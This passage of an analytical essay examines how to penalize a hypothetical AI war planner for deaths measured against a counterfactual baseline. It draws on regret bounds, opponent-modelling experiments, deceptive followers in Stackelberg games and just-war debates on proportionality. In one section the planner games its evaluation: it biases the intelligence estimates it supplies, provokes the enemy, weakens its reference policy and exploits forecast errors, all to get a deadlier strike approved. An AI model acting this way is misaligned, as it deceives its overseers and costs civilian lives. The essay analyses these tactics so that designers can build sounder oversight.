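If there are only a few broad policies to compare, the designer can drop the assumption and treat each policy as one arm of a bandit. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give a bound of order H√(T × number of policies) for this, provided the enemy reacts only to the current policy and always by the same rule. A planner could learn the enemy's reactions to Hold, Strike and Deter this way if it could try them in enough wars.

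### When the planner can't see the enemy's moves

In the 2024 paper the learner sees the state and the opponent's actions. In Arora (2026), *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, it receives only its own partial observations, as a planner does when it has to infer enemy movements from radio traffic and damaged roads. Policy regret can still be of order √T, times factors that depend on episode length, the opponent's memory and the complexity of the models considered. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve on √T in general, even against an opponent that always does the same thing.

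The algorithm chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable model still compatible with the evidence. It first plays this policy for a warm-up period so that the opponent can settle, and discards the data from that period. It then collects data for up to 2, 4, 8 and more episodes in successive phases, ending a phase immediately if the data are inconsistent with the favourable model. Arora proves that this check is necessary, because without it one ill-informed choice of policy can stay in use for a fixed share of all the episodes.

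The upper bound rests on the following assumptions:

- The opponent's strategy depends only on the learner's last m policies, through a rule that never changes.
- The opponent responds smoothly. If two policies would lead it to expect nearly the same action from the learner at some step, given what it has observed, it responds in nearly the same way at that step.
- If two models disagree about how the world works, the disagreement shows up with some minimum strength in a short run of the learner's observations.
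- The learner's set of models includes the true one, and a finite number of models can approximate the whole set.
- Every possible record has at least some minimum probability under every model, and a model that predicts the records well is also close to the truth about the hidden workings.

The smoothness condition rules out deterrence for the same reason consistency does. On a quiet front, the enemy expects the planner to stay put under both Hold and Deter, so the condition would require the enemy to respond to both in the same way.

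The third assumption is also doubtful in war. A commander can conceal reserves for months, so a short run of observations can't distinguish a weak enemy from a patient one. The true model may also well be missing from the planner's set. If no model in the set allows for a secret alliance, for example, the planner won't consider one, however much data it collects.

Arora relaxes the memory limit by letting the opponent's memory fade. The opponent keeps a running summary of the learner's policies, in which each past episode counts for γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is less than 1. In a war of T episodes, each new policy then needs a warm-up of roughly log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. If T is 1,000, the warm-up is 76 episodes when γ is 0.9 and 760 when γ is 0.99. In the second case, the planner would spend about three-quarters of the war waiting for the enemy to adjust to its first policy.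 Arora leaves opponents whose reaction rule changes over time as an open problem.

### Launderers who learn

A model of financial crime takes a different approach and separates the loss against a fixed opponent from the loss due to adaptation. In Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, banks pool their suspicions about money launderers, and a regulator freezes accounts on the strength of them. The launderers see which accounts it freezes and respond by splitting transfers, changing their timing or opening new accounts. The paper's main subject is whether governments should require banks to share information, but it also bounds the regulator's regret, at the order of

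√(T n log n) + δT(1 − γ)²

where n is the number of ways in which launderers can adapt and δ is the delay before they respond. Here γ governs how much credit banks receive for early warnings, with values near 1 giving the most. The first term is the cost of not knowing the best detection policy against a fixed opponent, and the second is the extra cost of adaptation.

The second term, which reflects adaptation, grows in proportion to time and eventually dominates. Ignoring constants, with n = 4, δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two terms after a million rounds are about 2,350 and 10,000. The bound is on external regret. Ni and colleagues didn't attempt to bound policy regret, citing the 2012 impossibility result. The second term therefore doesn't measure how launderers would have behaved if the regulator had followed another policy from the start.

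Ni and colleagues' simulation compares fixed and adapting launderers on synthetic data with 1.4 million transactions. Adaptation reduced the detection score by an average of 13.7% when the regulator used a constant threshold and by 1.2% when γ was 0.9. A war planner's designer could run the same kind of comparison. But the researchers programmed the launderers' reactions themselves, so the results depend on that assumption and can't reveal how real launderers would react.

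### What a planner could still learn

The 2012 guarantee still holds if a new enemy leader brings new goals, provided that the enemy's memory is short, because the loss functions can differ from round to round. However, the bound compares the planner with the best single policy for the whole war, which may work poorly against both leaders. Arora, Dekel and Tewari extend it to comparisons with plans that change policy up to s times, and the regret then grows by a factor of roughly the cube root of s.

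Even in a long war against a forgetful enemy, a planner with low regret may leave the designer without a reliable baseline. Low regret means that the planner has found a good policy, but a baseline requires an estimate of what happens under the reference policy, which a successful learner soon stops using if it is bad. Suppose the losses in the invented war are deaths divided by 20,000, and the loss per round is 0.25 higher under Hold than under Deter. With policy regret of 10,000 over a million rounds, the planner can have held for at most about 40,000 rounds, or 4%. It would probably have done most of that early on, so the evidence about Hold would be old by the time anyone used it to calculate a penalty. If the enemy's aims had changed since then, the baseline would be out of date. Updating it would require holding again, which would cause 5,000 more deaths a round than deterring.

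Some things are much easier to learn. Arora's 2026 analysis splits the learner's model into a part for how the world works and a part for how the opponent chooses. In the invented war, the first part corresponds to the table of deaths, which gives the toll for each pair of moves whatever the enemy's reasons. Each battle adds evidence about these tolls, and that evidence stays useful when the enemy changes its aims. The planner can also learn small reactions that recur often and have visible results, such as how soon the enemy moves its guns after a drone passes over. It may see hundreds of repetitions from an enemy whose habits depend mostly on the past few days. However, an enemy that knows it is being studied may behave misleadingly.

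The enemy's response to a policy the planner has never followed is much harder to learn, and the baseline usually depends on that response. Developers can solve the shortage of rounds by having the planner fight millions of simulated wars. But the simulated enemy's reactions come from its programming or training data, so the planner learns how whichever enemy model the developers chose reacts.

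## How can the planner or the enemy exploit the chosen enemy model?

A planner that trains in simulated wars learns to beat the enemy model its developers chose, partly by exploiting the model's mistakes. The same model also determines the baseline, so both the planner and the enemy have a reason to distort it. The planner benefits if the baseline is high enough to justify its plan, and an enemy that fears a strike benefits if the baseline is too low to permit one.

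Suppose again that the planner loses one point for every hundred deaths above the baseline. Striking is worth 20 points if the enemy raids or entrenches and 10 if the enemy waits, and holding is worth nothing.

### A convenient enemy

The penalty for Strike's 4,000 deaths depends on which enemy model the designer uses to work out the baseline for Hold.

| Enemy model | Baseline | Penalty for Strike | Strike's score |
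|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from a quiet period | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Best response | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Worst case | 200 | 0 | 20 |

Deter scores 0 in every row, so the planner chooses Deter if the baseline comes from the quiet period and Strike if it comes from either of the other models. The difference is 3,000 lives. With a baseline of 200, the planner is not penalised for any plan short of destroying the city.

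A sensible designer would not let the planner pick from this list, but the planner may well supply the intelligence estimates that go into the model, and a small bias in those estimates can be enough to get a plan approved. Suppose the honest estimate is a 40% chance that the enemy is a raider and a 60% chance that it is a garrison, which waits if the planner holds. The baseline is then 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30, and an authority that rejects any plan with a higher toll than the baseline will reject Strike. If the planner moves a little over five percentage points from the garrison to the avenger, the type that burns the city whatever happens, the baseline reaches 40 and the authority accepts Strike, and few analysts could prove that a 5% chance of an avenger is wrong.

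### Provoking the enemy

The planner can also change the enemy's real behaviour. Suppose the front is quiet because the enemy expects retaliation for any raid, and the designer sets the baseline at 10 deaths. The planner sends a patrol across the line, lets the enemy drive it back, and does nothing in reply. The enemy concludes that raiding is safe and starts to raid. If the designer now measures the baseline again, holding leads to 6,000 deaths, so Strike passes because it leads to only 4,000.

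This works only if the probe incurs a small penalty. A designer who compares each action with inaction, and correctly predicts how the enemy will react, penalizes the planner 60 − 10 = 50 points for sending the patrol. That is more than the 30 points it would have lost by striking. But a designer who uses a fixed-enemy model expects the enemy to go on waiting, and gives no penalty. The planner gains when the designer ignores the enemy's reaction before the probe and includes it in the baseline afterwards.

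The planner could raise the baseline without provoking anyone by making its own reference policy worse. If it sends away the troops who guard the suburbs, a raid will kill more people under the reference policy of holding, and every other plan will look better by comparison.

### Learning the model's mistakes

A planner can benefit from a wrong model without distorting anything. If it searches many plans for the one with the lowest forecast death toll, it tends to find plans whose death tolls the model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans would each kill 4,000 people, and the model's forecasts err independently with a standard deviation of 1,000. The lowest forecast will average about 760 deaths, below even the lowest of the baselines above. With only ten plans, it would average about 2,460.

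In *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a policy trains against an inaccurate copy of its opponent. They recorded the opponent's play, trained a model to imitate it, and then trained a policy to beat the imitation.

Their simplest case is a maze in which two players race to squares that carry prizes. Whoever arrives first wins the prize, and the other player loses the same amount. The real opponent took a nearby 4-point prize if the player headed for the 16-point one, and a 64-point prize if the player headed for the 256-point one. The records covered only games in which the player headed for the 256-point prize, so the imitation opponent always went for the 64-point one. In training against it, the new policy learned to head for the 16-point prize and won it every time. Against the real opponent it lost 4 points,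 again because records of how an opponent responds to one policy didn't show how it would respond to another.

Wu and his co-authors ran a larger test in Google Football, a simulated football game. Each of the four short drills had five independently trained opponents, with records of only five episodes per opponent. They compared the method above with two others. One ignores the records and trains by playing against itself. The other, their own cautious method, trains against the most damaging opponent that still roughly matches the records. The table gives the share of episodes each method won against the real opponents, averaged over the five. A defending team wins an episode if the attackers fail to score.

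| Drill | Trained against an imitation | Ignored the records | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one, defending | 40% | 30% | 61% |
| Three against one, attacking | 75% | 74% | 83% |
| Run, pass and shoot, defending | 47% | 46% | 59% |
| Counterattack, defending | 59% | 43% | 84% |

Training against an imitation helped on average, but in 7 of the 20 match-ups it did worse than ignoring the records. Policies trained this way won far less often against the real opponents than against the imitations, while the cautious method did slightly better in testing than in training. In a separate chase game, policies controlling the hunters scored between 21.3 and 27.8 after training against an imitation, depending on the quality of the records, compared with 29.7 for policies trained without the records.

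All of these opponents followed fixed policies, so Wu and colleagues measured only the harm from copying an opponent inaccurately. A war planner's model of the enemy may be just as inaccurate, and the real enemy can also change its behavior once it sees the plan.

### Should the penalty cover other people's reactions?

When the planner provokes a raid, it sends one patrol and the enemy does the killing. Researchers found a milder form of this problem in household robots, where it creates a dilemma. A robot that is penalized for everything people do in response to it gains by stopping them from doing anything, a tendency known as clinginess. Without that penalty, it can push a vase towards someone who is likely to break it and let that person do the damage.

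One way to leave people's reactions out of the comparison is to imagine that the robot does nothing while the person acts as if the robot had carried out its real plan. The person's actions are then the same on both sides, so they cancel out.

Krakovna doubted that penalizing a robot for people's reactions would make it put them in stasis. Stopping people from acting is itself a very large effect, so a robot penalized for large effects might prefer to influence people as little as possible. She suggested that the real trade-off might be between preventing the robot from undoing its own work and preventing it from manipulating people. Comparing its actions with inaction at each step discourages the first but allows the second, while comparing them with inaction from the start can do the reverse. She wondered whether some combination could avoid both problems. But the penalty must then count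 "stopping people from having effects" as an effect, and it's hard to see how to do that without again giving the robot a strong reason to undo its own work.

The dilemma changes when there is an enemy, because much of the purpose of a military strategy is to control the other side. Deter controls the enemy by threatening it, and saves 5,000 lives compared with Hold. The table below compares the two ways of penalizing the planner. In the first row, the baseline is 10 and the planner is penalized for everything that follows from its policy. In the second, the enemy makes the same move in the baseline as it does in response to the planner's real policy.

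| Penalty | Hold | Strike | Deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the enemy's reactions | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Leaves them out | 0 | 25 | 0 |

If the evaluation leaves out the enemy's reactions, Hold scores as well as Deter, so the planner has no reason to prevent the raids. Nor is it penalized for provoking the enemy. Whether the planner deserves blame for what the enemy does is a separate moral question, but counting the reactions gives it much better incentives here.

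It still has a drawback, because Krakovna's reply relies on a penalty for people's lost options, and a penalty based on the death toll ignores them. A planner that locked up every man of fighting age in the province would prevent raids, and if nobody died, it would receive no penalty.

### An enemy that feigns restraint

The enemy can exploit the model too. Suppose the designer fits the model to ten rounds in which the planner holds. An honest enemy raids, because that is its best response. The baseline becomes 60, the planner strikes from then on, and the enemy digs in. Each round then yields a payoff of 2 and causes 4,000 deaths.

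A deceptive enemy waits during those ten rounds. The baseline becomes 10, and the model predicts that the enemy would go on waiting if attacked. If that were right, Strike would gain 10 points and lose 15, so the planner keeps holding. The enemy then raids, getting 5 a round instead of 2, and 6,000 people die instead of 4,000.

During the feint, the enemy gives up 2 in each quiet round, since waiting is worth 3 and raiding 5. Each later raid gains it 3. After *n* quiet rounds, it gains overall if it can raid for more than 2*n*/3 rounds before the designer fits the model again. After ten quiet rounds, for example, it needs at least seven rounds of raids.

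Game theorists study such feints in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who chooses one to raid. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A, who gains 3 from an unguarded raid on area 1, or type B, who gains only 1. The ranger's best strategy against type A is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Type A then gets 0 on average and the ranger gets 1/2. Against type B, the ranger should split the time equally between the areas.

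A ranger who tries to learn the type by watching will fail, because type A does better by behaving exactly like type B. The ranger then splits the time equally, type A gets 1 instead of 0, and the ranger gets 0 instead of 1/2. Gan and his co-authors also construct games in which the ratio of what the leader could have had to what she gets by ignoring deception is unbounded.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in any game the follower can efficiently compute false aims that give him the best result possible through such deception, or come as close to it as he likes. If the leader learns only from the follower's responses, he can lead her to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself against the worst possible follower, by appearing ready to respond to every other strategy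 in the way that harms her most. The leader might check whether the responses are consistent with stable aims, but the follower can pass an important test of this kind without making his deception less effective.

The maximin value protects the leader in some games, but not in the invented war, because an enemy that can burn the city can kill 20,000 people whatever the planner does.

### When the enemy has to keep up the pretence

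A second paper, *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), found an even starker result for security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets. The attacker's best option is always to mislead the defender into playing her maximin strategy. She could have calculated that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so she gains nothing by learning.

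Both papers assume that the follower keeps up the deception after the leader has chosen a strategy. The second paper acknowledges that the attacker could gain more by switching back to his true best response, but leaves this option out because it would reveal the manipulation and complicate the game.

This assumption changes the result in the invented war. An enemy that had to keep acting like a garrison would wait as long as the planner held. It would get 3 a round instead of 2, and 1,000 people would die instead of 4,000. The deception would help everyone except a planner that wanted to strike. Gan and colleagues give a similar example based on the prisoner's dilemma, where a follower who pretends to prefer cooperation reassures the leader, and both do better. The harm in the invented war comes entirely from the enemy's switch back to raiding, and a real enemy may well value a raid more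 than its reputation for restraint.

*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) covers a deceiver who does switch strategies. The learner is the follower, and uses a bandit algorithm that favours actions that have done well or that it has seldom tried. The leader first rewards one action to build up its record, then changes strategy so that this action is no longer the learner's best choice. In the same way, an enemy that wanted the planner to hold could reward holding with a quiet front. The paper's proof that this deception beats openly committing to a strategy covers only games that meet certain conditions.

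According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), an opponent can manipulate some learners whose external regret vanishes, but not those whose swap regret vanishes. Swap regret compares what the learner got with what it would have got by consistently replacing one action with another, such as deterring every time it had held. Against a learner whose swap regret vanishes, an opponent can't do better in the long run than by openly committing to its best strategy. But this result applies when the payoffs are common knowledge, and an enemy that feigns restraint exploits the fact that they aren't.

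How much can an enemy gain if deception is costly? Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, give the follower a budget C for manipulation, which limits the total squared difference between his actions and his honest responses. In their game, the leader's regret over T rounds is of order

max(log T, min(C, T))

Ignoring constants, the leader loses about 7 over 1,000 rounds against an honest follower and about 100 against one with a manipulation budget of 100. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, her average loss per round never falls to zero, however well she learns. The formula comes from a game with simple quadratic costs, so it can't be used to calculate losses in a war, but it is a reason to ask how long an enemy can keep behaving unnaturally. The paper also has an example in which a little manipulation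 helps the leader, because it happens to correct a bias in her estimates.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) shows that a leader can improve her results by learning from a fully strategic follower who may deceive her, at least on average over the types of follower she might face. A designer can't rely on that average if the particular enemy the planner faces has a good reason to lie.

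An enemy may be able to disrupt the planner without knowing what it is trying to achieve. In *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021) trained attackers that saw only their victims' moves, and found that these attackers could still disrupt the victims' play.

### One model, fixed in advance

A designer can make inflation harder by using the same enemy model for the plan and the baseline. In the earlier example, giving the avenger a 5% chance raises the baseline from 30 to 39.5 but also raises the expected toll of Strike from 40 to 48, so the penalty falls only from 10 to 8.5.

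Using one enemy model for both sides of the comparison doesn't stop the planner from exaggerating the chance that the enemy is a raider. A raider and a garrison both dig in under fire, so Strike's toll is 40 with either enemy, while the baseline rises with the estimated chance of a raider. If the planner raises that estimate from 40% to 60%, the penalty disappears. Using one model also doesn't help against provocation, because once the planner has provoked the enemy, both sides of the comparison start from the new situation. And if the enemy has feigned restraint, the designer will be wrong about both sides of the comparison.

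Fixing the model before the planner's first move stops the planner from gaining by provoking the enemy. The baseline stays at 10 after the probe, so the planner still loses 30 points for Strike and 50 for holding while the enemy raids. But fixing the model early makes the enemy's feint more valuable, because the enemy has to behave well only until the designer fixes the model, and can then raid for the rest of the war without changing the baseline. Also, if the enemy gets a new leader with new aims, the model will still be based on the old ones.

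Gan and colleagues propose instead fixing in advance how the defender responds to whatever she learns. In their example, the defender has one guard for two targets. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on target A and 1 from a successful attack on target B, and the defender loses 1 in either case. She should guard A three-quarters of the time, which gives the attacker 3/4 on average. By pretending that A is worth only 1 to him, the attacker gets her to guard each target half the time, and he then gains 3/2 on average by attacking A.

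Now suppose she announces that whenever an equal split looks best, she will guard B slightly less than half the time. An attacker who really valued both targets equally would attack B, so an attacker pretending to value them equally must attack B too. He gets about 1/2, less than he would have got by being honest.

In the invented war, a similar rule is to follow Deter publicly whenever the records show a quiet enemy. If the enemy really is peaceful, Deter and Hold give the planner the same score, so the rule doesn't lower that score. A raider that has feigned restraint then gets 3 a round while it waits and −1 if it raids, so it can still pretend to be peaceful but benefits only if it remains peaceful.

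Good rules are harder to find in larger games. Gan and colleagues proved that, in general, no efficient algorithm can find a rule even close to the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is manageable with only a few types of follower, or in security games with a known list of types. In the second paper's simulations, the defender usually lost little by ignoring deception. She lost a lot when the list included an attacker whose aims were exactly opposed to hers, because every other attacker then had a reason to imitate that one. A designer who adds a worst-case enemy to the list for safety might create a similar opportunity for deception.

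### An independent estimator

Having someone with no stake in the planner's score make the estimate removes the motive to inflate it. It also offers a simple way to correct the search problem. Suppose the planner uses one set of forecasts to choose among its 1,000 plans, and a separate estimator then forecasts the toll of the chosen plan. If the two sets of errors are independent, the second forecast will average the correct figure of 4,000 deaths instead of 760.

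The second set of forecasts is a useful check only if the planner cannot see it while choosing a plan. If the planner can submit one plan after another until the estimator approves, it may find a plan that passes only because of the estimator's mistakes. The two sets of forecasts must also have independent errors. Two analysts who have studied the same quiet front, for example, may both wrongly believe that the enemy is harmless. Even an honest estimator can fall for the enemy's feint or misread a raid that the planner provoked.

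### Forecasts that reality can check

An independent estimator can still be careless, so a designer might reward accuracy. A common method is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who believes that a raid has probability *q* minimises the expected penalty by reporting *q*.

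This doesn't work properly if the planner is the forecaster, because it also profits from a higher baseline. Suppose the planner exaggerates the chance of a raider by *x*, and the fine is the Brier score multiplied by *s*. The baseline rises by 50*x* points, which saves the planner up to 50*x* in penalties, and the expected fine rises by *sx*². The planner gains most when

*x* = 25/*s*

With *s* = 1,000, the planner exaggerates by 2.5 percentage points. With *s* = 100, the formula gives 25 points, but the planner in the earlier example stops at 20 because the penalty for Strike has disappeared. A heavier fine reduces the exaggeration but cannot eliminate it if an honest forecast would leave Strike with a penalty. The designer therefore needs a separate forecaster as well as a scoring rule.

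Even then, forecasts can be checked against events only for the policy the planner follows. The planner could test the fixed-enemy comparison by cancelling the strike on a few secretly chosen nights, but it could test the adaptive comparison only by openly holding off until the enemy reacts.

Forecasts of death tolls are still useful because they can be checked after a battle. A forecaster who gets them wrong probably doesn't deserve much trust about the baseline, though one who gets them right may still have no special insight into the enemy's intentions.

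### A range of models

Wu and colleagues' cautious method considers every opponent that fits the records and prepares for the most damaging. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, take a middle course. They fit a model to the opponent's recorded behaviour but keep it close to five varied opponents that they trained beforehand. They tested the method on simulated robots that two agents control jointly, one trying to move the robot forward and the other backward. They report that their agent adapted to its opponent while remaining hard to exploit for a second opponent that trained against it throughout.

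Basing the penalty on the most dangerous enemy would weaken it, because that enemy gives the highest baseline. A better rule is to calculate the excess deaths separately under each enemy model and penalize the planner for the largest excess. Strike has no excess if the enemy is a raider, since its 40 deaths are below the baseline of 60, but it has an excess of 30 if the enemy is a garrison, so the penalty is 30.

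Under this rule the planner gains nothing by adding alarming models, because an extra model can't lower the largest excess. But it can gain by getting a model removed. If it persuades the designer that the enemy can't be a garrison, Strike carries no penalty. So someone other than the planner has to control the list of models and demand good evidence before removing one.

The rule also biases the planner towards restraint. Strike incurs a 30-point penalty if the enemy might be a garrison, even when the enemy feigns nothing. Hold always passes, because under every model it leads to exactly as many deaths as the baseline. If the enemy turns out to be a raider, the planner can hold and let 6,000 people die without penalty.

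The designer could instead compare the highest death toll each policy might lead to across both enemy types, raider and garrison. These tolls are 60 for Hold, 40 for Strike and 10 for Deter. This comparison puts the policies in the right order but uses no baseline.

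## Should the planner be charged for harm the enemy does in reply?

Even if we could forecast the enemy's conduct perfectly, we would still have to decide whether the planner should lose points for it. If the planner strikes and the enemy digs in among civilians, the deaths that follow depend on choices by both sides. Philosophers discuss such cases as questions of proportionality, the requirement that the harm a war causes not be excessive in relation to the good it does.

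### The argument over the baseline

Judging proportionality requires a baseline. *Proportionality and Necessity* (Hurka, 2008) illustrates this with a war to remove a dictator. The war will kill 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would kill 100,000 if he stayed in power. On balance the war saves 90,000 lives, and calculating that figure requires estimating what he would have done.

In *Proportionate Defense* (2014), McMahan distinguishes proportionality, which compares defence with doing nothing to prevent the threatened harm, from necessity, which compares different ways of achieving the same aim. If the aim in the invented war is to stop the raids, Strike fails the necessity test, because Deter also stops them with 3,000 fewer deaths. Whether Strike is proportionate depends on what would happen if the planner did not resist at all.

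Philosophers disagree about which alternative a war should be compared with. According to McMahan, *Was the Gulf War a Just War?* (Kavka, 1991) defends the simplest answer, which is whatever the state would most likely do if it stayed out of the war. McMahan thinks one objection to this is decisive. If a state would otherwise carry out a genocide, its humanitarian intervention would count as proportionate as long as it killed fewer people than the genocide would have. Similarly, a planner that would otherwise have burned the city itself could justify any of its three policies.

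Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion*, argues that the baseline must therefore include a "moral qualifier". This could mean using the most likely of the state's permissible alternatives, but Hurka instead uses the least beneficial one. Hurka describes two nations considering the same war, one of which would otherwise spend the money on its poor and the other on tax breaks for the rich. If the baseline is what each would really do, the more generous nation finds it harder to justify the war, which seems wrong. The least beneficial permissible alternative is the same for both nations.

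McMahan replies with the example of a state whose worst permissible alternative to war is to collect debts from poor countries. If a war would prevent it from collecting them, Hurka's baseline would count the debtors' relief as a good of the war and weigh it against the deaths of bystanders. McMahan concludes that proportionality counts the relevant harm that defensive action causes and the relevant good it does, especially by preventing harm that others would otherwise cause. It doesn't compare entire possible worlds, so what the state would have done with its money is irrelevant.

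### What these baselines assume about the enemy

This argument is mostly about the state's own alternative, but every proposal also needs a prediction of what the enemy would do. Even McMahan's requires an estimate of the harm others would otherwise cause.

In the invented war, the planner's alternative also always matters, because the enemy responds to it. The baseline is 6,000 deaths if "not striking" means Hold, and 1,000 if it means Deter. McMahan's comparison with doing nothing points to Hold, since Deter's standing order to strike back is a way of preventing harm. Hurka's baseline also points to Hold if both policies are permissible, because Hold is less beneficial. But if the planner's side has a duty to protect the city, Hold may be impermissible, in which case Hurka's baseline falls to 1,000. Kavka's baseline depends on which policy the planner would most likely have followed.

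In an earlier article, *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Hurka points out that doing nothing about aggression can encourage more of it. Returning to the earlier peace may no longer be possible, so a war's benefits include avoiding the harm that giving in would have encouraged. This is an adaptive-enemy comparison, although he doesn't use the term.

The moral qualifier covers only the state's conduct, but a designer could apply one to the enemy too. Hurka raises this possibility when discussing the 1991 bombing of Iraq. The bombing initially killed about 2,000 civilians. Many more died later, mainly because it had damaged water filtration plants, and the Iraqi government could have prevented some of those deaths by repairing the plants sooner. Hurka asks whether to count the deaths that followed from what the government actually did, or only those that would have occurred if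 it had acted as it should.

Suppose that raiding and digging in among civilians are both wrong, and that an enemy behaving properly would wait. The results, measured in hundreds of deaths, depend on where the designer assumes the enemy behaves properly.

| Enemy's response to Strike | Enemy's response to Hold | Effect of Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenches (40) | Raids (60) | Saves 20 |
| Behaves properly (25) | Behaves properly (10) | Adds 15 |
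| Behaves properly (25) | Raids (60) | Saves 35 |
| Entrenches (40) | Behaves properly (10) | Adds 30 |

A state at war has an obvious motive to claim that it saved 3,500 lives. It takes credit for preventing the raids but blames the enemy for the deaths that result from digging in. Even if the whole purpose of a defensive war is to stop an enemy's wrongs, that would justify counting the raids but not leaving out those deaths.

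### Civilians near the target

Hurka uses the case of civilians near military targets to test whether the enemy's choices should reduce the attacker's responsibility. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iraqi troops retreated into the city of Nasiriyah. The commander of an American artillery battalion that fired on the city held those troops responsible for any civilian deaths. International law seems to disagree. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids using civilians as shields, but adds that one side's violation doesn't release the other from its obligations.

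Hurka sees something in both positions and leaves the question unresolved. If an attack will kill civilians, that seems far more important than how they came to be in danger. But an enemy shouldn't be able to protect itself by behaving badly.

One compromise he describes would discount a harm in two situations. The first is when the victims' own wrongful choice leads to the harm, as when volunteers shield a target. The second is when somebody else's wrongful choice affects only how much harm the attack does, without starting a new harmful process. Harm to the civilians in Nasiriyah would count for less under this rule. But if NATO had resisted the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the Soviet Union had responded with nuclear weapons, the resulting deaths would count in full. In the invented war, the rule discounts the harm when the enemy digs in under attack, but not when the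 planner provokes the enemy into raiding.

In *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, Bazargan (2012) calls harm "collaterally enabled" if the enemy inflicts it directly and against our will because we fight, and wouldn't have inflicted it otherwise. For example, insurgents deliberately killed thousands of Iraqi civilians after the invasion of Iraq. Such harm can be predictable. By his own account, NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, told the American secretary of state that Serb forces would almost certainly attack civilians if NATO bombed Serbia.

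Harm counts as enabled only if the enemy "wouldn't have done it otherwise," so identifying it requires a model of the enemy. Attacks the enemy would have made anyway don't count, however wrong they are.

Bazargan doesn't count the deaths of human shields as enabled harm, because the attacker kills them, though the enemy's part in their deaths might still justify a discount. This distinction matters in the invented war, where the enemy's digging in raises the death toll by 500 if the planner holds and by 1,500 if it strikes. So 1,000 of those 1,500 deaths occur only because the planner attacks an enemy that has dug in, and the planner's own fire presumably kills those people.

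### No charge, full charge or something between

The best argument against charging the planner is that free agents are responsible for their own choices. *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences* (2012) describes a group of citizens facing mass murder by their own government. A rebellion would succeed quickly with few casualties, but it would frighten a dictator elsewhere into killing so many of his own people that the total harm would outweigh the good. The article takes it as an unproven intuition that the rebels may still defend themselves. It then considers three reasons for holding foreign rescuers to a stricter standard and finds none entirely persuasive.

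Other examples make it hard to accept that such harm never counts. In *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War*, McMahan (2011) imagines a mugger who will kill bystanders if his victim tries to keep a wallet. It would be strange if those deaths had no bearing on whether the victim should resist. Bazargan describes a choice between two ways of saving ten people. One requires killing an innocent person, and the other would lead someone else to kill a million. If the deaths we lead others to cause count for nothing, we would have to choose the second.

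McMahan supports charging the planner in full by comparing two ways of achieving a just aim. One would kill some innocent people directly. The other would kill nobody directly, but would certainly provoke the enemy into killing a larger number. He thinks we should choose whichever leads to fewer deaths. If we discounted deaths because the enemy chose to cause them, we could pick the way that leads to more. Charging the planner in full doesn't excuse the enemy. Hurka and Bazargan both point out that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to divide between the parties, so the same death can count in full against each.

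The main objection to full charge is that it allows moral blackmail. Someone ready to kill millions whenever anyone opposed him could make all resistance disproportionate. Bazargan also suspects that full charge would condemn virtually every war, perhaps including the one against Nazi Germany. McMahan accepts that scrupulous people are vulnerable to blackmail, and says that only the no-charge view, which he rejects, would remove this vulnerability. But he adds that defying a blackmailer may deter others, which counts as a benefit of resisting.

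Charging the planner for only part of the harm is an attempt to avoid both extremes. By 2014, McMahan found this the most plausible of the three options. He reasoned that if it matters whether an agent causes a harm or merely allows it, it should also matter whether that agent or someone else causes it. Bazargan is sympathetic to discounting such harm as a general rule, but argues that the discount doesn't apply to an army occupying foreign territory.

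Bazargan imagines a police force that could free one serial killer to hunt down a worse one, and thinks the police may not do this even if it would save lives, because they have a special duty to prevent such crimes. An occupying army is in effect the government, so it has a similar duty, and attacks on civilians that it enables should weigh at least as heavily as deaths it causes as a side effect. A state that only bombs from the air has no such duty, so the attacks it enables would count for less. How much the harm the enemy does in reply counts against a war planner would therefore depend partly on who controls the city.

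Courts sometimes ask instead whether the intervening act was foreseeable. *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences* describes a decorator whom a court held liable for a burglary because he had left the house unlocked. In another case, a local council's workers damaged a water main and made a house unsafe, so the tenant left, and squatters then wrecked it. The court cleared the council because squatting was unlikely in that neighbourhood. This defence would rarely help a war planner, since predicting the enemy's response is part of its job.

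### Charging for the 4,000 deaths

When the planner strikes and the enemy digs in, 4,000 people die, compared with 2,500 if the enemy had waited. As an illustration, treat the difference of 1,500 as due to the enemy's choice, and let *v* be the weight those deaths receive, from 0 for no charge to 1 for full charge. The deaths charged to the planner, in hundreds, are then

25 + 15*v*

The next table uses a baseline of 10 and the planner's gain of 20 points for striking an entrenched enemy.

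| Charge for the enemy's choice | Deaths charged | Penalty | Strike's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (*v* = 1) | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Half (*v* = 0.5) | 32.5 | 22.5 | −2.5 |
| None (*v* = 0) | 25 | 15 | 5 |

Holding is worth nothing, so the planner strikes if *v* is less than 1/3.

If the baseline is 60, with the enemy raiding, 50 of those deaths are also due to the enemy's choice. A designer who discounts such deaths consistently has to lower the baseline to 10 + 50*v*. The difference between Strike and the baseline is then

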